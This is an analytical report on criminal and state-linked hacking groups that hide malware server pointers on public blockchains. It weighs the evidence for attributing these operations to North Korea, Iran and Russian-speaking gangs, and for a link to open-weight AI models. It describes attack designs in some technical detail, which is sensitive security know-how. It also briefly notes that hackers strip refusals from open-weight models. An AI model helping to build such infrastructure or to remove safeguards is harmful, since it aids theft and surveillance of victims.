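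UNC5142 used the Chrome notice from late 2023 to mid-2024. It then switched to fake error messages to persuade visitors to run a malicious command on their computers. Later versions imitated a "prove you are human" test, a privacy agreement and a Cloudflare security warning. In November 2024, the group replaced its single contract with three. The first directed the script to the second, the second held code for identifying the visitor's computer, and the third stored the fake page's current web address and the key to decrypt the page. Legitimate developers use a similar design to make their contracts upgradable.

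According to Magee and colleagues, a typical update cost UNC5142 between $0.25 and $1.50, and the first deposit in one of the group's wallets could pay for several hundred updates. Chainalysis recorded two writes a day across all groups before mid-2025. At that rate, 300 updates would equal about five months of activity by all groups combined.

The pages installed several well-known password-stealing programs, but Google doesn't attribute those programs to UNC5142. The group may have been distributing them for other criminals, in which case it specialised in reaching victims and left the theft to its customers.

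As of October 2025, Magee and colleagues at Google had seen no activity from UNC5142 since late July. The rise in malicious writes began at about that time, so the group is an unlikely cause if it stopped then. But it may have moved to BNB Smart Chain's free test network, where Trend Micro later found four ClearFake contracts. Their owner probably created the oldest in mid-2025, around the time Google stopped seeing activity from the group. Or someone else may have taken over ClearFake's code.

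### What "Russia-linked" means

"Russia-linked" here means Russian-speaking criminals. 채 describes the Russian-speaking groups in the Chainalysis report as criminal organisations that rent out malware, and Haldane's story in Claims Journal names only North Korea and Iran as examples of countries with state-backed groups. Neither reports any evidence that the Russian government directs the rental business. Readers could easily take Uko's headline to mean that three governments were involved, because it places "Russia-linked groups" directly after "Iranian and North Korean state actors".

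Calling a group "Russian-speaking" is a weaker claim than calling it "Russian". Many people in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan speak Russian, and criminals of various nationalities use it to do business with one another. Russian text in malware is a clue to who wrote it or who was meant to buy it, but it doesn't show where they live.

The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) describes direct, indirect and tacit relationships between Russia-based criminals and parts of the Russian state. It looked at which criminal services the Russian authorities acted against and which they shielded, mainly between May 2024 and September 2025. A gang that officials choose to ignore may benefit from the state without taking orders from it. The people behind the rental business could have such an arrangement, but their language alone isn't evidence of one.

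By Chainalysis's figures, North Korean and Iranian groups account for two-thirds of recent activity. The remaining third must cover every criminal group, whatever language its members speak, and any other government that uses the technique.

### Malware for rent on Polygon

In a malware rental business, a developer builds the software and the system that directs it, and other criminals pay to use them. Each customer infects different people and may collect the stolen data on a different server, so each needs a separate pointer. According to Chainalysis, the Russian-speaking operators store these pointers in contracts on Polygon. Chainalysis found one wallet managing several contracts at once, with separate ones for different customers or campaigns.

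If a hosting company shuts down one customer's server, the operator can write a new address to that customer's contract without affecting the other customers' devices. Separate contracts also give customers some protection from each other's mistakes, because a researcher who captures one customer's malware finds only that customer's contract. This protection is limited, since the ledger shows that the same wallet manages the other contracts.

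Chainalysis also connected the addresses to fraudulent cryptocurrency tokens and to clipboard hijacking, in which malware waits for a victim to copy a cryptocurrency wallet address and replaces it with the thief's, so the victim sends the money to the thief. Both take money from ordinary cryptocurrency users, which fits the description of the group as criminals.

The ledger can show that one wallet controls several contracts, but it doesn't record rental agreements. A gang running five campaigns of its own would leave much the same pattern as a developer with five customers. An investigator would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as an advertisement, messages between the seller and a buyer, or malware samples that clearly came from different attackers. 채's summary doesn't include the evidence Chainalysis relied on for this point.

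### Aeternum, a loader that uses Polygon

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has analysed malware that shows how such a product can work. It carries the name "Aeternum C2 BotNet Loader", which reads like a name on a sales listing. It infects Windows computers and installs whatever its operator chooses. A seller can therefore offer the same program to customers with different aims, such as stealing passwords or mining cryptocurrency.

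The first sample that Unit 42 studied copied itself into a folder on the computer and set itself to restart after every reboot. It then requested values stored on Polygon through access providers, contacting 22 different contracts during the analysis. One decoded value was a command for infected computers to download a file from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The sample fetched a genuine copy of PuTTY, a common remote-login tool, and a malicious component. Unit 42 thinks the harmless file was probably there for testing, and notes that the attackers could replace it with malware under the same name. The malicious component collected details of the computer's hardware and security settings and sent them to the attackers, with a screenshot, through the messaging service Telegram. Some of the component's text was in Russian.

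A second sample used the same kind of Polygon request, but the contract returned a link to a page of settings for XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's processor. With these settings, the miner would shut down security software, and it would pause if the victim opened a tool for inspecting running programs. The same package installed XWorm, a remote-control program. The XWorm file still had the default name from the kit that generates it, so whoever assembled the package had apparently used ready-made parts.

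These differences are consistent with several customers adding their own payloads to a common loader. But a single developer trying out different ideas could also produce them, and the copy of PuTTY suggests that at least one sample was still being tested.

Aeternum's operators encrypt many of their instructions, but the encryption is weak because the loader derives the key from the contract's address, which is public. Unit 42 wrote a program that recovers an instruction from only that address and the stored text. VMRay's *Threat intelligence insights pivoting off the blockchain* describes two other malware families, SharkStealer and ArechClient2, that keep the key inside the malware, so an analyst needs a copy of the malware first. If Aeternum's developer sells the same design to everyone, every customer has the same weakness.

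Aeternum may or may not be the rental service in the Chainalysis report. Both use Polygon, involve multiple contracts and have some connection to the Russian language, but other malware has these features too. SC Media's *New Russian-speaking threat actor UAT-11795 targets US and Europe with novel malware* (2026) summarises research by Cisco Talos on a group active since June 2025. The group hides malware in installers for legitimate software, steals passwords and cryptocurrency, and keeps a fallback channel in a Polygon contract. Elastic Security Labs' *Credential harvesting that survives takedowns* describes REVSTEALER, another password stealer with backup server addresses on Polygon.

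The 22 contracts that a single Aeternum sample read from are also hard to explain. If the operator gives each customer or campaign its own contract, one customer's malware should need only one or a few. The sample may have been an unusual build, and Unit 42 suspected that it differed from other versions because they couldn't find the contract addresses stored in the program. The best test would be to compare wallets. If the wallet that Chainalysis identified also manages Aeternum's contracts, Aeternum and the wallet's operator are almost certainly the same business. Without that match, it is safer to treat them as separate.

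UAT-11795, REVSTEALER and a third Aeternum sample use the blockchain as a backup. Malware that contacts the blockchain only after its main server fails may run for months without sending the requests that a company's security team is looking for. The attackers may also write to the blockchain very rarely, so a successful operation could add almost nothing to Chainalysis's count.

### Ransomware, worms and software packages

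Netskope's survey covers eight unrelated malware families on three types of blockchain. Three of the families show how the technique has spread to other kinds of crime.

DeadLock is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its Polygon contract points to a messaging relay, so the dead drop appears to protect the conversation the gang needs to negotiate a payment with the victim. *DeadLock Ransomware Leverages Decentralized Infrastructure to Increase Operational Resilience* (2026), by the malware-scanning service PolySwarm, lists targets on five continents, in industries including mining, manufacturing and hospitality. PolySwarm also classes DeadLock as ransomware-as-a-service, meaning its developers let other criminals use it, usually for a share of the payments.

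GlassWorm is a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. The security company Koi, whose research Netskope cites, found it on Open VSX, a marketplace for code editor extensions. Part of its code used characters that don't appear on screen, so a programmer checking the file could miss it. GlassWorm's operator can't know in advance where all the copies will end up but doesn't need to, because every copy checks the same Solana wallet.

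ChainDrop, the August 2026 attack on npm packages, combined a dead drop with a large supply-chain attack. The malware sent stolen data to a domain named in a single Ethereum contract. Chainalysis's count probably doesn't include the attack, because its data seems to end in June. Netskope says ChainDrop shows that the technique has reached "commodity" supply-chain attacks, routine ones that don't require an especially advanced group.

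### How renting spreads the technique

To run a dead drop from scratch, someone has to write the contract, buy coins to pay the fees, keep the wallet's key safe, and write a loader that can contact access providers and decode what they return. An experienced developer can do this, and UNC5142 was doing it by late 2023. Many criminals are better at tricking people than at writing software, and might never have tried it.

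Renting lets them skip most of that work. The developer builds the system once, and the customers choose a payload and find victims. Chainalysis reportedly believes that small groups with little technical ability can now rent infrastructure comparable to that of state-linked hackers. Judging by Aeternum's encryption, some of what's on offer falls short of that standard, but customers still benefit from a server address that nobody can delete.

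A small number of skilled people can therefore produce a lot of activity. If a hypothetical developer had 30 customers who each moved to a new server once a week, the developer would make 30 writes a week, or just over four a day. That is about twice the rate Chainalysis recorded for all groups before mid-2025. None of the customers would need to understand smart contracts or ask an AI model to write one.

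This business extends an older one, bulletproof hosting. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes companies that lease criminals servers that are difficult to shut down. These companies tolerate abuse, respond slowly to complaints or not at all, operate through layers of resellers and move their equipment often. Their customers use the servers to control malware, steal passwords and negotiate with extortion victims. The long-established providers are now under pressure, but demand remains and newer providers are taking their place.

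Criminals who use a dead drop still need hosting companies, because their malware needs somewhere to send what it steals. But a dead drop makes losing a host less disruptive, so police pressure on hosting companies may give criminals another reason to pay for a dead drop.

In March 2026, Recorded Future (2026) predicted that the market for rented criminal services would keep growing across many types of malware and make it easier for newcomers to take part. This suggests that renting was already lowering the skill required. Its analysts also expected attackers to use AI more to evade detection and keep their operations running, but had not yet widely observed this in the infrastructure behind attacks.

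AI could still affect the rental market in either direction. An amateur who can get working code from a language model has less reason to pay a developer for it. But a developer might use a model to build the rented system, and dozens of customers would then benefit from AI without using it themselves.

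## How do North Korean hackers use it?

In the best-documented cases, North Korean hackers approach software developers with fake job offers and use blockchain dead drops to rob them. UNC5342, Google's label for one North Korea-linked group, has delivered malware this way since February 2025. That was several months before the release of the Chinese AI models, which Chainalysis uses as the starting point for measuring the rise. In October 2025, Kojusner and colleagues reported that this was the first time Google had seen state-backed hackers use the technique. By then, criminals had been hiding code in smart contracts for about two years.

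### The fake job interview

UNC5342's attacks are part of a campaign that Palo Alto Networks named Contagious Interview. The hackers pose as recruiters on LinkedIn and job boards, often claiming to represent a well-known technology or cryptocurrency company. Kojusner and colleagues report that the hackers have also invented employers, including "BlockNovas LLC" and "Angeloper Agency", and built websites and social media profiles for them.

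Once a developer shows interest, the recruiter moves the conversation to Telegram or Discord and sets a coding test. To take the test, the developer has to download a GitHub project that contains malware. In another version, the developer joins a video interview, sees a fake error message and installs a "fix" for it.

Developers are good targets because they run other people's code all the time, and a coding test is a normal part of applying for a job. Their computers may also hold passwords for their employers' systems. Kojusner and colleagues say the campaign aims to steal money for the North Korean government, which is under international sanctions, and to gather intelligence from technology companies.

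Ransom-ISAC investigated one of these approaches in September 2025. A recruiter on LinkedIn had offered contract work on a blockchain project at a very high daily rate, then held a short interview and shared a private GitHub project. The target grew suspicious because the interviewer's face didn't match the profile picture, and their accent and internet location didn't fit where they claimed to be from. The interviewer also repeatedly asked the target to run the project, about ten times in all, and avoided questions about where the code came from.

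The target didn't fall for it, and the investigators opened the project on an isolated system. The project imitated a real online-shop program and contained tens of thousands of files. The malware was in a settings file for the web pages' design, where a developer would have little reason to look.

### JADESNOW and INVISIBLEFERRET

In the attacks that Kojusner and colleagues analysed, the coding test installed a small loader, often from a package on npm. The loader read a smart contract on BNB Smart Chain to fetch JADESNOW, which mainly downloads other malware. JADESNOW then looked up transactions on Ethereum to fetch INVISIBLEFERRET, the backdoor that gave the hackers remote control. The loader requested the data from several access providers, and a free account was enough despite its strict usage limits.

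INVISIBLEFERRET is older than the group's use of blockchains. The original version was written in Python, a programming language that many computers don't have installed. The version on Ethereum used JavaScript, which the victim's computer was already running for the coding test. It ran in memory, so antivirus software had no program file on the disk to scan.

Kojusner and colleagues found it unusual for one attack to use two blockchains. They suggested that separate teams of North Korean hackers might handle different stages, but this is only a guess, and the lower fees on BNB Smart Chain are another possible reason.

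The group updated its contract on BNB Smart Chain more than 20 times in four months, at an average cost of $1.37 per update. Google also connected the contract to a supply-chain attack in June 2025, in which hackers compromised npm packages belonging to two sets of tools for building apps, React Native Aria and GlueStack. Developers could have installed those packages without speaking to a recruiter.

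Besides copying files, INVISIBLEFERRET could try to install Python and run an extra component that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The browser data included login cookies, which can let a thief into an account without the password. The component sent what it found to the hackers' server and to a private Telegram chat.

### The design on three blockchains

The malware from the September 2025 interview used Tron, Aptos and BNB Smart Chain. Ransom-ISAC calls the method "Cross-Chain TxDataHiding" because the attackers store everything in transactions and don't need a smart contract.

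The loader first looks up the latest transaction from a particular Tron wallet. That transaction's data contains the identifier of a BNB Smart Chain transaction, written backwards. If the Tron lookup fails, the loader gets the identifier from an Aptos account instead. The loader then fetches the BNB Smart Chain transaction, which contains an encrypted program, and decrypts the program with a key stored in the loader. The encrypted material includes the address of the attackers' server.

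The loader does this twice, with a different Tron wallet, Aptos account and key each time. One lookup leads to a remote-control program, and the other to a downloader for OmniStealer, which steals passwords and wallets. Ransom-ISAC gave it that name because it takes almost everything of value on a developer's computer, including source code.

The group seems to have switched to this design in June 2025. According to Google's figures, the owner of the older contract had updated it more than 20 times by about the start of that month. By December, Ransom-ISAC could find only 23 transactions involving it in total, so the owner had hardly used it since. Most of the activity on the Tron wallets began in early June.

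That was around the start of the rise that Chainalysis measured, and the new design takes more writes. One update to a contract can redirect every infected device, but replacing both programs in the new design can take six writes, two on each blockchain. A group that switched to the new design could greatly increase its writes without infecting any more devices.

However, this operation was too small to explain much of the rise. Ransom-ISAC found 52 pointers in the Tron wallets. Even if the hackers copied each one to Aptos and posted a new program for it on BNB Smart Chain, they would have made 156 writes in about six months, or just under one a day. Chainalysis's daily average rose by nine. If North Korean groups were behind a large part of that increase, they must have had other dead drops or become much busier in 2026.

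### What the fallback protects

The loader can still get the pointer from Aptos if the company that answers its Tron requests blocks them or has an outage. The loader also has two access providers for BNB Smart Chain and tries the second if the first doesn't respond.

But the Tron and Aptos routes both lead to BNB Smart Chain, so a company that blocks its computers from reading that blockchain cuts off both without having to block Tron or Aptos. The attackers can't get around this by changing the pointer, because the loader always looks for the program on BNB Smart Chain. They would have to install a new loader, which is difficult on a device they can no longer reach.

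The attackers have to update the pointer on both Tron and Aptos, because the two blockchains don't copy data from each other. If they forget Aptos, a device that falls back to it will receive an old program, which may try to contact a server that no longer exists.

The fallback doesn't protect the attackers' servers, and OmniStealer was stored on one of those rather than on a blockchain. According to Ransom-ISAC, an infected computer had to send information about itself to the servers before it could download the stealer. If a hosting company had shut the servers down, the loader could still have read all three blockchains, but the theft would have stalled until the attackers posted a new address.

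The hackers changed servers. Ransom-ISAC decrypted the remote-control programs posted from the BNB Smart Chain wallet and found seven server addresses, which first appeared between June and November 2025. The three oldest became less common after Ransom-ISAC published its first two articles in October. The hackers may have been retiring servers that the articles exposed.

The attack relies on ordinary servers, so Ransom-ISAC's description of the whole arrangement as "takedown-proof" is too strong. Ransom-ISAC also estimates that the blockchain part costs about $1 to set up and $0.15 to update, compared with $250 to $1,250 a month for conventional infrastructure. But the hackers still had to pay for servers, so the dead drop added very slightly to their costs instead of reducing them.

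### Linking the Tron wallets to UNC5342

The evidence that UNC5342 ran the three-blockchain operation is strong, and anyone can check most of it.

The two Tron wallets in the September malware needed coins to pay transaction fees. Ransom-ISAC and analysts who specialise in tracing cryptocurrency found that a single wallet had supplied the coins to both. That wallet also led them to a third Tron wallet that contained pointers. All 52 pointers led to the same wallet on BNB Smart Chain.

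Kojusner and colleagues had already published that wallet's address, listing it as the owner of the contract from which UNC5342 distributed JADESNOW. Ransom-ISAC found the same contract. This match is the strongest part of the attribution. Google had been tracking a group and Ransom-ISAC had started from one fake interview, but both found the same wallet. Readers can compare the two published addresses and look up the transactions on the public ledger.

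The same people were probably funding both the BNB Smart Chain wallet and the wallet that paid the Tron fees. Ransom-ISAC found that one wallet had sent coins to both, using a service that moves money between blockchains to reach the second. This makes it unlikely that an unrelated hacker wrote the pointers to UNC5342's programs, although one could have, since anyone can read the programs.

Chainalysis also links the design to UNC5342. Its September 2026 report may have relied partly on the earlier work, since the addresses had been public for months. Its agreement therefore adds some support, but less than the match between Google and Ransom-ISAC.

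### Linking UNC5342 to North Korea

The matching wallet shows that two sets of analysts found the same hackers, but not which country the hackers work for. Linking them to North Korea depends more on judgement, starting with Google's assessment that UNC5342 is North Korean.

Ransom-ISAC's technical work supports this assessment but couldn't establish it alone. Ransom-ISAC wrote that the hackers' targets and priorities "strongly suggest" North Korea. North Korean hackers are known to use fake interviews to target developers and steal cryptocurrency, but other thieves want cryptocurrency too and can copy methods that work. The remote-control program also resembled DEV#POPPER, malware that researchers had seen in earlier fake interviews, but someone else could have copied or bought the code.

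The money is a more direct link to North Korea. Investigators usually trace stolen coins forward to where the thief cashes out, but here they mostly worked backwards from the fees to try to find who had paid for the malware's infrastructure. Ransom-ISAC reports that one wallet involved received more than $25,000 in a dollar-linked cryptocurrency between October 2024 and April 2025. When the analysts followed money onward from this wallet, some of it eventually reached addresses associated with North Korean thefts.

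"Eventually" matters because the money can pass through several wallets and services on the way, and each step makes it less certain that the same people still control it. The analysts also found a connection to Huione and Xinbi Guarantee, which they call hubs for North Korean money. Online scammers use both as well, so dealing with them is a sign of crime but doesn't indicate the criminals' nationality.

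Nine days later, Crystal Intelligence, the company that did the tracing, was much more confident. *How we proved North Korea's blockchain malware campaign* (2025), by its marketing team, calls the connections a "smoking gun" and "direct financial relationships", and says they include addresses from the theft at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Crystal Intelligence sells tracing software, so it has a reason to present its results as proof. The longer article, which two of its analysts produced with Ransom-ISAC, describes a less direct trail and is the better guide to the strength of the evidence.

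The two accounts also differ on some strange files analysts found in related transactions, including a chest X-ray, a sample medical report and an audio recording. Ransom-ISAC said their purpose was unknown. They might be tests, an attempt to mislead investigators or part of a hacking competition. Crystal Intelligence wrote, "This is testing."

The investigators had three other clues:

- **An internet address in Vladivostok.** Someone used it to access one of the wallets. It belongs to TransTeleCom, a Russian company that has provided North Korea with internet access since 2017. This would be useful evidence, but Ransom-ISAC attributes it only to "collateral sources", and the blockchain doesn't record internet addresses, so outsiders can't confirm it. TransTeleCom also has many Russian customers.
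- **Activity on weekdays.** The hackers mostly made their transactions during the working week. This suggests that hacking was their job, but people in most countries work on weekdays.
- **Old wallets.** Some of the money had sat untouched since 2021. Crystal Intelligence sees this as evidence of long-term planning by a state. The hackers could also have bought old wallets or gone back to ones they had forgotten about.

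All of these clues fit North Korea, and Google reached the same conclusion from its own investigation. North Korea is therefore likely responsible, but this has not been proved. Ransom-ISAC itself ends its article by saying that in many areas the case "raises more questions than answers".

### Newer activity on Solana

Attacks are harder to attribute when investigators have no matching wallet. *UAT-12643* (Raghuprasad, 2026) describes a group that hides encrypted server links in Solana memos and distributes Overlord, a remote-control program. The group also uses a password stealer and malware that replaces copied cryptocurrency addresses. Its victims seem to include cryptocurrency holders, gamers and people who use internet phone software, possibly in Europe, a broader range than the developers targeted in Contagious Interview.

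Cisco Talos thinks, with low confidence, that the group may be North Korean. A probable North Korean group had used Overlord before, and other researchers had reported that Lazarus, a well-known North Korean group, used Solana memos. But Raghuprasad notes that other attackers use both. A dead drop on a particular blockchain is therefore weak evidence of who made it, especially once published research lets others copy the method.

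This also affects the share of malicious writes labeled state-backed in the Chainalysis report. A label based on a shared wallet is much more reliable than one based on a familiar technique, and the published percentages don't show how many labels are of each kind.

### Victims and losses

Nobody has published a count of the people UNC5342 has infected through blockchain dead drops. Kojusner and colleagues say the campaign has led to "numerous cryptocurrency heists" but give no number or total.

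Ransom-ISAC searched GitHub for two pieces of text that appear in the malware and found 62 matches in public code. Most of the projects involved web development or blockchains. The matches don't measure the number of victims, because a project might have infected many developers or none. The search also couldn't find private projects like the one in the September interview.

Basis Desk's *DPRK Fake Interview Scheme Behind Binance Hack* (2026), an AI-written news article, reports that Chainalysis verified more than $14.3 million in losses to individuals and cryptocurrency projects from dozens of North Korean fake-interview attacks over 18 months. The total probably misses some thefts, because it includes only losses that Chainalysis could verify. It also isn't limited to UNC5342 or to attacks that used a dead drop, so it doesn't show how much money the technique helped to steal. The hack in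 the article's title, a $6.4 billion theft from the exchange Binance in October 2026, shouldn't be added to that total, because Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) attributes it to a different North Korean group, TraderTraitor, based on blockchain activity in the hours after the theft.

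## What have suspected Iranian state hackers done on Bitcoin?

Chainalysis reports that suspected Iranian state hackers used Bitcoin transactions to direct their malware to a command-and-control (C2) server. They encoded the directions in small payments to a well-known address historically tied to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified creator, and infected devices monitored that address for updates. Chainalysis links the hackers to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence.

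The address's owner isn't involved. Anyone can send coins to any Bitcoin address, and the recipient can't refuse a payment or remove it from the public record. As 채 explains, the address served only as a permanent reference point that infected devices could find.

### Why use somebody else's address?

A Bitcoin transaction can have several outputs, so an attacker can use one to send a tiny sum to the famous address and another to carry the encoded directions. The whole transaction then appears in the address's history, which malware can request from an access provider. The attacker can't get the coins back, so each update costs the payment plus the transaction fee.

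Many people look up Satoshi's addresses out of curiosity, so a request for one doesn't look suspicious. Paying an address of the hackers' own would have been just as permanent, but an access provider could block that address without affecting anyone else, whereas blocking a famous one would turn away ordinary users. The hackers also don't need to keep the private key to Satoshi's address safe. If their malware accepts payments from any sender, they can switch wallets without changing the malware.

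The famous address doesn't hide the wallets that pay it, a risk that UNC5342 also accepted when it sent transactions to Ethereum's burn address.

### Telling messages from other people's payments

People still send small sums to Satoshi's addresses as tributes, and the malware has to ignore them. The source doesn't explain how, but the malware could check who sent each payment. The Bitcoin network accepts a payment only if someone has signed it with the paying wallet's private key, so malware that contains a list of the hackers' wallets can reject everyone else's messages. But anyone who captures the malware also gets the list.

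The malware could instead try to decode every recent payment and discard any that doesn't produce a usable server address. A tribute would almost never produce one by accident. But an analyst who had worked out the code could send a small payment that directs infected devices to a research server, and so find out which victims to warn. A rival criminal could try to take over the devices in the same way.

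A digital signature would make a takeover much harder. If the malware obeys only a server that can prove it has the hackers' private key, a false message might redirect devices, but the server they reached couldn't give them orders. *Iran's APTs and the U.S. Enterprise in 2026* (2026), by the threat-intelligence company KELA, describes an Iranian group that added signature checks to lock researchers out.

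Other people's payments could also keep the malware from seeing a message. If it read only the 20 newest payments, for example, anyone could displace the hackers' message by making 20 small ones, and a burst of tributes might do so by accident. The hackers would then have to post it again.

### Tornado, the closest public match

Chainalysis doesn't name the hackers or their malware. The closest match in public research is Tornado, a program used by an Iranian group that researchers call Infy or Prince of Persia. This is an inference from similar descriptions, and Chainalysis may mean another group.

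The security company SafeBreach described a new version, Tornado 51, in February 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), this version looks for its C2 server's domain name by first calculating possible names, then decoding others from blockchain data. KELA identifies the blockchain as Bitcoin and says Tornado looks for particular values in the part of a transaction that sets who may spend the coins, and unscrambles text from the data fields. Since the spending conditions effectively identify the recipient, Tornado may be picking out payments to a particular address. That would fit the method Chainalysis describes, but neither KELA nor The Hacker News mentions an address tied to Satoshi.

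Tornado may also differ in not watching an address for updates. Tomer Bar, who was SafeBreach's vice president of security research, called the domain names it gets from the blockchain "fixed". He may have meant only that Tornado doesn't calculate them. But if it reads the same old transactions every time, the group would gain little of the benefit Bar assumes it wanted, which was being able to choose new domain names without updating the malware.

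Infy had good reason to want that flexibility, because in 2016 Unit 42 gained control of several of the group's C2 domains with help from the parties responsible for them. This cut the hackers off from their victims and let researchers notify those victims. Palo Alto Networks' *Prince of Persia* (2017) reports that the group's next malware, Foudre, included new features to prevent another takeover. Posting domain names on Bitcoin would also help, because defenders can't calculate the names in advance.

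KELA wrongly calls the resulting domains "untraceable", because an analyst with a copy of Tornado can decode the same names. *Iranian-backed APT C2 in U.S* (gHale, 2026) says the group used "blockchain-based exfiltration", which would mean sending stolen data out through a blockchain. This is probably also a mistake, because KELA describes Tornado reading from Bitcoin and says the stolen files leave through the C2 connection and the messaging service Telegram.

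### The evidence for a link to the Ministry of Intelligence

Chainalysis based its attribution on the malware family, decoding method, timing and server infrastructure, as well as the Bitcoin activity. The payments alone would be weak evidence, because criminals have used Bitcoin this way for years. Redaman's operators were doing so in 2019, and *Bitcoins, Blockchains, and Botnets* (Saias, 2021) describes a cryptocurrency-mining botnet that hid its backup server address in Bitcoin transactions.

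Shared malware is good evidence that the same group carried out two attacks if that group wrote the malware and kept it private. Tornado builds on older programs by Infy, a group whose earliest known activity The Hacker News (2025) dates to December 2004. A new operation that used the same code would probably involve the same developers. However, Check Point Research has found that hackers linked to the ministry increasingly use criminals' malware and infrastructure. Anomali (2026) reports that MuddyWater, an Iranian state group, adopted a Russian botnet called Tsundere, which is controlled through Ethereum. When hackers rent malware, investigators may be able to identify its developer but not the customer who used it.

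Decoding the payments can confirm that they are messages. If code taken from the malware turns a payment into the address of a server that infected devices later contacted, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But the match doesn't identify the sender, because other hackers could have copied the decoding method.

Analysts can use a payment's timestamp to check whether it came shortly before infected devices moved to a new server. A match would link the payment to the operation. To link the operation to a government, they need to compare its timing with what the government was doing.

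On 8 January 2026, the Iranian authorities shut down the internet across the country in response to protests, and the hacking group Infy stopped maintaining its servers the same day. SafeBreach saw the group setting up new servers on 26 January, the day before the government relaxed the restrictions. The Hacker News calls the timing "concrete evidence" of state sponsorship, and KELA finds it hard to explain without state coordination.

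The stop in activity is weaker evidence than that, because a national blackout would also have cut off private hackers in Iran. The early return is more revealing because it suggests that the group had internet access before the public did, or knew when the blackout would end. But a member outside Iran could have set up the servers.

Hackers often reuse domain registrations, hosting companies and control software, which helps analysts connect their operations. Fadda (2026) reports in *Prince of Persia* that Whisper Security found 58 domains that Infy had registered but not yet connected to a server. If a Bitcoin payment decoded to one of those domain names, that would be strong evidence linking it to the group.

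A server's location is much less useful. Semperis, the security company where Bar now works, found that Infy had moved to a US hosting company (Palmer, 2026, *Iranian Hacking Group Found Hosting C2 Infrastructure in the US*). gHale adds that the group now shares servers with legitimate websites and other attackers' sites. Two malicious sites on the same server may therefore be unrelated.

KELA also describes more direct evidence of state support. When researchers took over Infy's domains in 2016, the Telecommunication Company of Iran blocked and redirected traffic to protect the group, which is help an ordinary criminal gang would struggle to get.

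This evidence points to the Iranian state but doesn't identify the Ministry of Intelligence. Iran's Revolutionary Guard is also associated with hacking groups. Computer Weekly's *Iranian APT seen exploiting GitHub repository as C2 mechanism* describes one, probably sponsored by the Guard, that used GitHub as a dead drop for its server's location. In July 2026, KELA wrote that nobody had publicly attributed Infy to a specific Iranian service. If Chainalysis means Infy, it made a more specific attribution two months later. If it means another group, the evidence from Infy's servers and the blackout doesn't support its attribution.

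A match with an operation already tied to the ministry would be more persuasive. According to Anomali, the FBI formally linked the hacking group Handala to the ministry in March 2026. Hive Pro's *Iranian MOIS Leverages Telegram-Based C2 in Espionage Campaign Targeting Dissidents* attributes a spying campaign that began in autumn 2023 to Handala and MuddyWater, and links both groups to the ministry. The campaign's malware receives commands through Telegram, as Tornado can. But many unrelated hackers, including UNC5342, also use Telegram, so analysts would need to find shared code or servers to establish a match.

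Much of the public evidence about Infy also comes from one researcher. Bar co-wrote Unit 42's 2016 report on the group, then investigated it at SafeBreach and Semperis, so agreement between those reports isn't independent confirmation. KELA says the hackers also tried to infect people investigating them by putting a password stealer, disguised as a victim's files, in their own Telegram channel. They could plant false clues in the same way.

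The ministry's role in the Bitcoin payments is therefore still only suspected. The evidence for it could be much stronger than the public evidence about Infy if Chainalysis has matched the payments to malware and servers that a government has already attributed to the ministry.

### Spying and access

채 doesn't report what the malware took from its victims, so the best guide to the hackers' aims is the record of similar Iranian groups. Infy mainly gathers information about people. Palmer reports that its malware can steal documents, take screenshots and record sound from an infected device. Infy's traditional targets include Iranian dissidents, diplomats and journalists at Persian-language outlets such as BBC Persian. Deeba, in *Iranian APT 'Prince of Persia' Resurfaces With New Tools and Targets*, reports victims across Europe and in Iraq, Turkey, India and Canada.

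The group seems to choose its targets carefully. KELA says SafeBreach's research in late 2025 revealed at least 46 victims in more than 20 countries, with 22 in the United States, 21 in Russia and 18 in Germany. Those three figures add up to 61, so they can't be a breakdown of only 46 victims, but either total is small for a group that has operated for about two decades.

UNC5342 is more interested in money. But both groups steal passwords and login cookies, so you can't always tell the motive from a list of stolen files. The same password might let a thief empty an account or a spy read someone's email for a year.

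A lasting way to reach infected devices is especially useful for spying. A thief may need only a few minutes to copy a wallet's keys and can then spend the coins without the device, but someone listening to a dissident's conversations needs the device to keep sending recordings. If the server receiving them goes offline, the surveillance stops until the malware finds another.

Spies can also use their access for sabotage. In August 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned hackers linked to the ministry over breaches of American infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026). Anomali says Handala destroyed 200,000 devices in an attack on the medical technology company Stryker. KELA does not link a Bitcoin dead drop to any such attack.

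## Did open-weight AI cause the rise?

AI may have contributed to the rise in malicious writes, but nobody has published evidence that the hackers behind it used the Chinese models. Chainalysis found that the rise came after the models' release, though the best-documented hackers in its report were already using blockchains by then.

### The argument for AI

Criminals first used a public blockchain to direct malware in 2013. Twelve years later, the groups that Chainalysis tracked were making only about two blockchain writes a day in total, although the technique was already cheap and hard to take down. Those advantages can't explain why use suddenly grew, so a good explanation has to include something that changed around mid-2025.

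Capable open-weight models were new around that time. According to 채, Chainalysis argues that powerful AI tools reduced the expertise needed to build command-and-control (C2) infrastructure. A hacker who knew nothing about smart contracts could ask a model to write one, along with the loader that reads it.

Open-weight models are also especially attractive to criminals. OpenAI and Google can block people who misuse their AI services, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, but they can't block hackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers. Hackers can also modify the model so that it stops refusing requests. Vitaly Kamluk of TitanHex told Bloomberg that this gives malicious developers "greater control over the model and more privacy". State-backed hackers may value that privacy more than most, because they wouldn't want an American company to read their requests.

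Open-weight models made the technique easier, attackers had good reasons to choose them, and use of the technique rose fivefold within a year. It is therefore plausible that these models caused the rise, but the main gap in this account is that it includes no example of a hacker using one to build a dead drop.

### Which models?

Chainalysis describes the models in its summary as Chinese, "high-capacity" and open-source, but doesn't name any there, and its measurements can't single one out.

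Cointelegraph dates the rise from July 2025, the month Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder, two well-known models that were good at writing software. But DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had released R1, an open-weight model that could also write code, in January 2025. People in the industry were also worried about unrestricted models before July. SlowMist's *first half of the 2025 report* (2025), a review of blockchain security, has a section on them under "Fraud Tactics".

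The choice of starting date affects how the evidence looks. Google has tracked UNC5342's use of blockchain dead drops since February 2025, five months before the July releases but only a month after R1. If Chainalysis had measured from January, UNC5342 would appear to have adopted the technique just after a powerful Chinese model was released. Neither starting date shows that the group used such a model.

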